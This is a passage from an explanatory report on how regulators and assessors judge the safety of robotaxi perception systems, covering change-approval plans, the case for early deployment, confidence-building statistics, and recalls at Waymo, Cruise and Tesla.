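A robotaxi company could write a similar plan. The plan might allow retraining on additional images while the sensors, the network's design and the ODD stay the same. Each new detector would have to meet the overall limit of 1 miss in 1,000 on a sealed test set, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 at night in heavy rain. Engineers would review every regression found in replay, and the company would return to the old version if misses exceeded a stated threshold. Driving in a new city or removing the lidar would need separate approval.

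| | Approving each change | Approving a plan for changes |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority examines | The new version and its test results | The permitted changes, the tests and the pass marks |
| What it has to trust | That the results represent real driving | That the tests will stop a bad version nobody has yet built |
| Main advantage | It can question a surprising result before release | The company can fix known faults sooner |
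| Main weakness | Review takes time, and a fix may wait for it | A regression that the tests do not cover goes straight to the fleet |

If the plan's pass mark permits each version up to 5% more misses than the one before, to allow for measurement error, twelve monthly updates could each pass and together increase misses by 80%. To prevent this, the plan should compare every version with a fixed limit and with the version that the authority originally examined.

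Approving a plan does not reduce how much evidence a new detector needs. For example, checking that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 critical encounters at night in heavy rain takes about 30,000 such encounters without a miss. If a tenth of the fleet's critical encounters happen in those conditions, collecting that many takes six years. The company could not test a monthly release this way with fresh road data alone, so before approving the plan, the authority would have to decide whether staged or simulated encounters can supply the rest.

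## Can a promise to improve make today's risk acceptable?

The robotaxi company needs years of driving to show that its detector meets the limits, and it can do most of that driving only after release. Its safety case will therefore probably promise "continuous improvement". Developers use this phrase for four different claims:

| Claim | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later safety: the system will be safer in future | A policy argument for allowing the technology on the road | Whether the present version is safe enough |
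| Knowledge: early use teaches things that nothing else can | A decision to run a pilot | How much risk the pilot may impose |
| Limited exposure: the fleet stays small while the company knows little | A limit on the expected number of injuries | The risk in each encounter |
| Quick repair: staff will fix faults soon after finding them | A limit on how long a detected fault stays on the road | Faults that nobody detects |

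None of these claims changes the injury rate on the day of release. If that rate is above one per 100 million miles, the fleet does not meet its limit, whatever the company does next year.

A promise of quick repair also depends heavily on how soon staff notice a fault. Suppose a new fault causes one extra critical miss a week, and monitoring detects one miss in ten. On average, the company takes ten weeks to detect the first miss. If the repair takes another four weeks, the fault lasts 14 weeks and causes 14 critical misses. Halving the repair time would prevent two of them, while monitoring that detected half of all misses would prevent eight.

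### The case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra of RAND, who co-wrote the earlier study of test mileage, and her colleague David Groves made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated cars go on sale when they are slightly safer than human drivers.
2. They improve faster in widespread use than they would in testing.
3. They keep improving until they are nearly perfect.
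4. Early crashes do not stop the programme.
5. Waiting for nearly perfect cars therefore costs lives.

Kalra and Groves compared a policy that allows autonomous vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across the 500 possible futures they modeled, early introduction saved more lives than waiting in most futures in the near term and in all of them in the long term. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

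RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of these futures in detail:

| | Early introduction | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

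With early introduction, the cars become nearly perfect only five years sooner, but people start buying them 20 years sooner. Most of the 520,000 extra lives saved probably come from these earlier sales, because households take decades to replace their cars. This part of the argument is weaker for a robotaxi company, which can put 1,000 finished cars on the road in months.

RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

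### Does each premise hold?

The argument assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that the RAND study assumes the cars' safety at deployment is perfectly known and treats only later improvement as uncertain. A developer, however, must decide whether to release its cars without knowing how safe they are. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has become safer than a human driver.

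A 10% advantage is especially hard to prove. At the American rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, cars that were 10% safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles for an even chance of showing it with 95% confidence. That would take the example fleet 500 years. In practice, a regulator applying the early policy could not distinguish cars that are 10% safer from cars that are 10% more dangerous.

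The premise that improvement depends on deployment is weaker for perception than for driving as a whole, though it was plausible in 2017, when developers had only small test fleets with safety drivers. A camera records the same pedestrian whoever is driving, so 1,000 ordinary taxis carrying a developer's sensors could collect as many images as 1,000 robotaxis, and could run the new detector without letting it control the car. Only deployment can show how people behave around a car with no driver, or how often a missed detection leads to injury when nobody is there to brake. Deployment also brings in fares, which may be the more pressing reason for it. A developer learns nothing from extra miles about the pedestrians its detector misses unless somebody notices the misses.

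RAND's model calculates how many lives a given improvement would save, but it cannot show that improvement will continue, because the user chooses how the cars' safety changes over time. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a more encouraging result, that the total number of accidents over a system's life has an upper limit if every accident or near miss has some chance of leading engineers to remove its cause. However, they warn that repairs to a learned system might only make its failure rate fluctuate, with no clear downward trend. In the robotaxi example, retraining the detector fixed 60 misses but introduced 30 new ones, which shows how this could happen.

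Kalra herself doubts the premise about early crashes. She told RAND that a backlash against a crash could halt the industry and potentially cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right time to introduce the cars is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash would end automated driving for good, and waiting carried no such danger. Based roughly on the two futures above, early introduction would then save more lives on average only if the chance of that backlash was below about 47%. That threshold is high, but a developer's safety case is a poor place to estimate how the public would react to a death.

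The RAND argument gives a government good reason not to demand near perfection, but an assessor cannot use it to judge whether a particular detector is safe enough to release.

### The objection that risk must be acceptable now

Traditional safety engineering requires the first unit sold to be safe enough without any later change, so a future repair cannot support a claim that the unit is safe enough now. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) is consistent with this, since the lifetime it covers includes the first day.

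Averaging risk over many years would allow what this position forbids. Suppose the robotaxis run at three times their risk limit for two years, and then a new detector brings them down to half the limit. On average, they would cause three serious injuries in the first two years, when the limit allows one, and two over the next eight, when the limit allows four. The ten-year total of five equals the limit, so a company judged on its average would pass, even though the later improvement does nothing for the three people injured at the start.

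Supporters of early deployment reply that human drivers will keep injuring people while deployment is delayed. This is a strong reply if the automated cars are already safer than those drivers. It does not help a developer who cannot show that they are, because early release might then injure more people at first and bring no later benefit.

The people who take the early risk have mostly not agreed to it. In RAND's account, early adopters wait in line to buy the cars, and a robotaxi passenger chooses to get in. A pedestrian on a crossing makes no such choice and may not know that the approaching car runs a new version of the software. RAND's totals count lives saved without regard to who bears the risk, so they can't be used to judge whether it is fair to expose people who haven't agreed. Medical researchers address a similar problem in drug trials by asking each participant for consent,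 but a robotaxi company cannot ask everyone who crosses the road.

The nearest substitute is a decision by a public authority that answers to those people. For that decision to mean much, the company has to do more than promise that the cars will improve. It has to tell the authority how large the risk might be, how uncertain the estimate is, and who is most exposed.

### A third of the miles at three times the risk

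Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury per critical encounter. At three times that limit, the full fleet would cause an expected 1.5 serious pedestrian injuries a year. If the company cut the fleet's mileage from 50 million to about 17 million miles, the expected number would fall to 0.5, the same as for a full fleet at the limit. But the chance of serious injury in each critical encounter would still be 3 in 100,000.

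The effect on residents depends on where the company cuts its fleet. If it keeps a third of its cars and spreads them over the whole city, each resident meets them a third as often and bears the annual risk the company originally planned. If it withdraws to one district and runs as many cars there as before, people in that district bear three times the planned risk, and everyone else bears none.

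A cap can increase the total number of injuries. If human drivers seriously injure four pedestrians per 100 million miles, as before, and take over the 33 million miles the robotaxis give up, they would injure 1.33 people a year. The robotaxis would injure another 0.5, for a total of 1.83, compared with 1.5 for the uncapped fleet. If the robotaxis' true rate were 12 per 100 million miles, the cap would reduce the total from 6 to 3.33. A cap therefore helps mainly when the company has badly underestimated the rate.

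### Building confidence from safe driving

When a system is new, much of its risk comes from the possibility that the assessment was wrong. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from that 10%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such assessments can fail.

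The same reasoning shows what early driving can contribute. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the robotaxis cause one serious injury per 100 million miles but sees a 10% chance that the true rate is 50. Bayes' rule gives these figures:

| Miles without a serious injury | Chance that the rate is 50 | Average estimate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.9 |
| 2 million | 4% | 3.0 |
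| 5 million | 1% | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1.0 |

The car has not changed, but the assessor has good reason to think the risk is lower. Gathering this evidence over the first 2 million miles would cause only 0.12 injuries on average, compared with about 3 if the company ran the full fleet for a year regardless.

Early driving is much worse at exposing moderate errors than large ones. If the assessor's alternative is a rate of 3 instead of 50, driving 10 million miles without an injury reduces the probability of that alternative only from 10% to about 8%. A small pilot can therefore protect the public from a disastrous detector without showing that the detector meets its limit.

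Bishop and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for deciding how fast a fleet may grow. They ask how much further it can drive before the chance of a mishap reaches a chosen level, and call that distance the *confidence horizon*. The assessor supplies one belief, the probability P that the system has no fault of the relevant kind. After a period without a mishap, the confidence that the fleet will drive k times as far again without one is at least the lowest value of

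[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past driving without a mishap. The value is lowest at an intermediate x, because a terrible system would probably have failed already and a nearly perfect one would probably survive the next period too.

For 95% confidence, the method gives these horizons:

| Prior probability of no relevant fault | Further miles per mile already driven | Further months per month already driven, if the fleet grows steadily |
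|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The last column is lower because a growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. With steady growth from zero, total mileage rises with the square of time, so the multiple in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1. Bishop and colleagues also describe a fleet of specialised vehicles, such as trucks in a mine, that operates five vehicles for two years before expanding. If the operator then adds ten a month, the horizon drops to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year instead keeps it above 15 months.

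Since a pedestrian detector is never free of faults, Bishop and colleagues suggest an approximation for early tests, in which P is instead the probability that the mishap rate is below some low value. The approximation works only while even that low rate would add almost nothing to the risk. Robotaxis exactly at their limit have a 1% chance of a serious injury in one million miles, which the full fleet drives in about a week. After 11 weeks, the chance would reach 10%. The approximation therefore suits a pilot of a few cars much better than a fleet of 1,000.

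One mishap would destroy the confidence built up this way, and the method would have to be extended to describe how confidence recovers. Like the earlier calculations, it assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues do not combine it with the methods for updated systems, leaving that to future work.

Changes in operating conditions raise a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes each setting by how often scenarios occur in it, and reuses evidence from one setting in another if the assessor is confident enough that the new setting is no more dangerous. Its example moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer on the same roads. A cautious company usually expands in the opposite direction, from easy conditions to harder ones, so this assumption would often fail when the company wanted to use it.

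### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner start from a circular problem: only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. They propose releasing a system when its *expected* safety is acceptable, even though the company cannot yet be highly confident of the result. In exchange, the company accepts stricter duties after release. They call this a "positive trust balance", and it rests on four things:

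- The company analyses, simulates and tests as much as is reasonably practicable.
- It follows established engineering standards and avoids known bad practice, such as training a network on the data reserved for validation.
- It tracks safety performance indicators (SPIs), investigates every incident and near miss, and fixes problems without waiting for a pattern of crashes.
- It has a strong and open safety culture.

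In one example of why testing is not enough, a developer has 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving to feed the simulator, and 10 million miles of road tests to check it. A hazard that arises once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are many such hazards, the fleet will keep encountering ones that are not in the simulator.

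Koopman and Wagner's proposal would let a company release a system with less confidence that it meets the safety target, but the company must still expect the system to meet it. They explicitly reject setting a low initial target on the promise of later updates. They also reject using the immaturity of machine learning methods as an excuse for neglecting ordinary functional safety.

Much then depends on whether "expected" means most likely or average. In the airliner-style example, the most likely rate for the robotaxis is one injury per 100 million miles, exactly the limit, but the average is 5.9. Koopman and Wagner write of an acceptable mean, so this fleet should not be released. Even if the most likely rate were half the limit, the assessor could allow only about a 1% chance that the true rate was 50 injuries per 100 million miles before the average exceeded the limit. A developer who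 reports only its best estimate could easily overlook this. The standard is therefore stricter than it first appears, at least for an assessor who allows for a serious mistake.

The proposal's weak point is that it relies on conduct that an assessor can't verify on the day of release. A company can show its monitoring tools and past response times, but its willingness to stop the service becomes clear only when an SPI looks bad. An authority could reduce this dependence by making the response a condition of approval, for example by requiring the company to suspend service after a stated number of critical misses.

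### What the UN drafts mean by continuous improvement

The UN rules treat improvement mainly as a duty on the manufacturer's organisation. UN News (2026) reports that they require an audited safety management system covering the automated driving system's whole life cycle. In some of the guidance proposals that GlobalAutoRegs lists, "continuous improvement" refers to the safety management system, not the car. A manufacturer could improve its staff training, record-keeping and decision-making without reducing the number of people its detector misses.

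The drafts also do not guarantee that every fault will lead to a repair. In May 2026 the European Commission and its Joint Research Centre proposed new guidance on continuous improvement processes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would analyse all occurrences after deployment, but they would not have to take corrective action after every analysis, and they could close an occurrence without carrying out every action they had identified. They would decide what to address by weighing the consequences of the problem against the effects of making a change. A month earlier, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) had proposed clarifying how monitoring and analysis lead to updates, and deleting the word "expected" so that the explanation would not imply an obligation.

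This flexibility makes sense for learned systems because hurried retraining can make them miss things they previously detected. A UN document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again before a controlled update.

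The guidance document, in a version dated 13 November 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs, reached the UN's vehicle regulations forum that month, ahead of a possible vote in March 2027. If the Commission's wording stays, a manufacturer could follow the guidance and still leave a known weakness in the fleet. A safety case that relies on quick repair would then itself have to specify which faults the company will fix, how soon, who may decide not to fix them, and whether the cars keep driving in the meantime.

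## What have recalls and investigations shown about finding and fixing faults?

A promise of quick repair depends on staff noticing faults soon and on their repairs working. Waymo's recalls provide a way to check both, because its filings with NHTSA give dates for each step. The company changes the software or restricts where and when the cars drive, and it has often done so before filing. Robotaxi recalls seldom require cars to return to a garage.

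### Waymo and stopped school buses

All American states require traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children on a two-lane road without a median. The bus signals this by flashing red lights and extending a stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and moved the car on. This regression came from two parts of the system that had worked acceptably together until one of them changed.

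Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and passed it before the stop arm had retracted. On the same date, according to a media report, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, near children getting off. That report prompted the federal inquiry of 17 October, described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA knew of only one incident but thought earlier ones were likely, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

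In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault and of 12 police citations for it, the last on 14 November.

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had meanwhile counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one of them, according to The Robot Report, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

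The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it did not change how they drove.

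The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 19 December a bus camera in Austin recorded a Waymo car moving through an opposing lane while a child prepared to cross to the bus. By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations, and Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the update complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

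The update may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period after the update is much longer. If there had been 12 violations in those nine weeks and 13 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have followed the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. By Austin's own count, there were 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two, which included the winter holidays, so the rate seems to have fallen. But a lower rate would not be enough to support Waymo's claim that it had fixed the problem.

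The absence of citations since March is also weaker evidence than it appears, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

### Perception, behaviour and human error

The fault Waymo reported in its filing was in the cars' behaviour. They recognised the bus and began to respond correctly, so a better detector would not have helped. The best documented later event had a different cause.

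On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

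At least three things contributed to this violation. The software could not determine by itself whether the signals were active, which is a perception problem. The assistant made a mistake. The car acted on one person's answer, although it could have waited until the stop arms retracted. An update that corrected only the priority-vehicle feature would not have prevented any of these problems.

A safety case that counts remote assistants as a safeguard therefore needs evidence of how often they are wrong in cases that are hard for the software, since those are the only cases they see. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

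The August release also may not explain every violation before November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked whether the behaviour was old, in which case Waymo had either overlooked it or left it alone, or new, in which case validation had missed a regression. Waymo's filing supports the view that it was new, but Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, and any violation from that month must have had another cause.

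Waymo chose to compare itself with human drivers, who are a poor standard here. Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, and people drove five of them. Blad cites an estimate, based on a survey of school transport officials, of 42 million illegal passes a year across the country. Waymo says it is "superior to human drivers" around school buses, but Koopman's rough estimate is that its record was perhaps ten times worse than theirs.

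To settle this, the two sides need to know how often the cars meet stopped buses. Waymo has said only that it handles "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, the 12 citations over seven weeks would be about one per 1,200 encounters. The true rate of violations would be higher, since many buses have no camera. NHTSA has asked how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped bus.

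### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but did not stop, and the flood swept it into a creek. As with the school buses, perception had largely worked but the response was wrong. The Next Web attributes the failure to the lack of any rule requiring the car to stop for water in its path.

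Waymo responded to this one event the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

The restrictions failed within a month. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that it had flood measures in place but that the storm was "unpredicted" and rapid. The flooding began before the National Weather Service issued its warning. AJC later reported that one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta for a week and also suspended it in several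 other cities. San Antonio had been without service since late April.

In Atlanta, Waymo had restrictions based on forecasts but no dependable way for its cars to handle a flood that nobody had forecast. Such restrictions are a good interim measure because they can be in place within hours, but they don't protect anyone from weather that forecasters miss. The invented robotaxi company would face the same problem with snow, so its revised argument does not rely on forecasts alone.

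### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving from 20 April until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

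Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception failure, and others gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The filing joins these causes with "and/or" and does not divide the 13 events between them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem lay in perception.

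The second remedy addressed both causes. From 16 June, new software improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

By November, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways after three cars drove into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

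Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Both covered its 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo filed the first after its cars had entered closed lanes 11 times. It had no final remedy for the freeway fault and was keeping its cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the freeway fault.

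The November entries may have causes that the June software was not meant to address. This makes little difference to the workers behind the cones, but it is important for the safety case, because a developer who fixes each cause separately may be working through a heavy tail of ways the system can misread a closed road.

### Perception failures at Cruise and Tesla

None of those recalls followed an injury. The crash that ended driverless service at Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was much more serious. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

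Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated in its recall filing that, before the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In the invented robotaxi fleet, this fault alone would reach the injury limit at the lower rate and ten times the limit at the higher one.

Testing by mileage would probably have missed this fault. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a human driver. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such event over that distance is between 5% and 39%. The estimated rates span a factor of ten, which reflects how hard it is to estimate a rate from one event.

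California suspended Cruise's permits that month. In 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million because its reports of the crash had left out the dragging, the detail that revealed the fault. Regulators rely heavily on a company's own account of an event for their monitoring.

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras and requires a person to supervise. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigators set out to examine whether the system can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately.

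A robotaxi's safety case contains the same claim, that the car detects when it is leaving its design conditions. This claim is harder to support for a system that relies on one type of sensor, because the glare that hides a pedestrian also affects the images the system would use to measure visibility. The four crashes show that a supervising driver is not always an effective safeguard, perhaps because the glare also impairs the driver's vision. They do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in such conditions.

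### Who found the faults, and how long it took

| Waymo fault | Time in the fleet before the first known event | What revealed it | First measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | About a month | Field monitoring, a media report and bus cameras | Software update, complete after eight weeks | Violations continued |
| Entering flooded roads | Up to four years | A car that drove into a flood | Restrictions, the same day | Another car got stuck a month later |
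| Entering closed freeway lanes | Up to four years | Six entries in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions after nine days, then operational changes | Seven entries a month later |

The second column is based on the dates in the recall filings. The two 2026 filings cover systems produced since March 2022, so those weaknesses may have been present for years before a particular flood or road closure exposed them. Field monitoring works best on faults that are new and common, like the school bus fault, which appeared about a week after wide deployment.

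The first measure was insufficient in all three cases. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate for fixes, and they are a biased sample, because a fault that the first update cures leads to no second recall and gets little press coverage. Waymo presumably corrects many problems at the first attempt. But it knew regulators were watching these faults and had strong reason to fix them thoroughly. Developers who promise quick repair in a safety case should therefore estimate the time until a repair works, not just until the first update is released. For the school buses, Waymo completed its first update after eight weeks, but NHTSA was still questioning the result a year later.

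Outsiders helped reveal the school bus violations. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on bystanders. Austin's cameras recorded each event whether or not Waymo's software recognised it as a violation. Blad reports no documented incidents in Los Angeles, which could reflect good driving or a lack of cameras.

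Their footage could also test Waymo's monitoring. If Waymo had found, say, 15 of the 19 violations in Austin before the district reported them, that would suggest its monitoring catches roughly four in five. NHTSA asked the company how it had first learned of each incident, but Waymo has not published how many it found first.

Waymo's recalls can support opposite conclusions about the company. Engineers found a rising trend, corrected it outside the normal schedule and restricted service within a day of a single flooded car, which is how field monitoring is supposed to work. But the recalls also list faults that every check before release had missed. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* lists earlier recalls for collisions with telephone poles, for gates and chains, and for a crash with a towed truck. A company that looked less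 carefully, or reported less, might have fewer recalls even if its fleet were more dangerous.

All of these faults had visible results, with a car ending up past a stop arm, in a creek or behind a row of cones. When a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back, there is no visible result, so past recalls are almost no help in estimating how quickly a company would find that fault.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

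Waymo weighs these faults against its crash record. When it announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios. That matches the 92% reduction Waymo reported earlier over 56.7 million miles.

The reliability of such a figure depends on the number of crashes behind it. Suppose human drivers would have had 60 injury crashes with pedestrians over the same distance and an automated fleet had five. The estimated reduction is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 97%. If human drivers would have had six serious injury crashes and the fleet had one, the estimated reduction is 83%, but the interval runs from 7% to more than 99%. The evidence is therefore weaker for serious injuries, and weaker still for deaths. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, while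 RAND's method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a fleet's death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

Koopman's main criticism is that different software drove the earlier miles. The release that passed school buses was new. At two million miles a week, it drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, after the first 100 million had been recorded. Those earlier miles did not show how the new release would behave.

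Crash rates also leave out most of what the recalls describe. Waymo reported no collisions with school buses or in the closed freeway lanes, so a comparison of injury crashes omits those events. Whether they should count against the company depends on how close they came to causing harm, which crash totals don't measure. One reader of Koopman's article objected that cars may be worth having if they are much safer overall, even if they are worse in a few rare situations. This is the argument for positive risk balance, and accepting it here would shift risk onto children at bus stops.

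A collision in Santa Monica shows why the choice of benchmark matters. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a stopped SUV near her school. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Using its model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

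That comparison assumes a human driver in the same place at the same speed. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car going 15 mph just before it reached her. Waymo's car may well have detected her and braked better than an attentive person would have. But a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars might have been going slower to begin with. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

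## Where do assessors find these arguments weakest?

Waymo's reviews before release missed the faults that later led to its recalls. An independent assessor provides another chance to find such faults before release. The *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes an assessor as someone outside the teams that design, develop and operate the system who judges whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system meets them. An assessor who confirms only that the robotaxis' detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 critical encounters has not judged whether that requirement is adequate.

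### What assessors can see

UL 4600 sets rules for the safety case rather than the car. Its 281 pages consist mostly of prompts about things a developer might forget, such as whether the car can detect black tyre treads on a freshly paved road. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a company establishes conformance through a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor may be one of its own employees. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. The company receives no certificate and need not announce the result.

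UL says the standard does not define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever creates the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that, for perception, the draft that went to a vote called for at least the rates of missed objects and ghost objects. An assessor could use that clause to demand the robotaxi detector's miss rate, but not any particular value for it.

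Under the UN instruments, government authorities can run their own tests. Proposed guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors choose test scenarios based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. Assessors could run these scenarios in simulation, and inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. Testing a company's claims is a good way to catch false ones, but it is less likely to expose hazards the safety case omits. According to a footnote to another proposal, no single measure of test coverage is robust.

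Much will also depend on the skill of the authority that grants an approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' notes from a January 2026 session, Britain's delegate said the competence requirements apply only to that authority, not to those in other countries that receive the approval.

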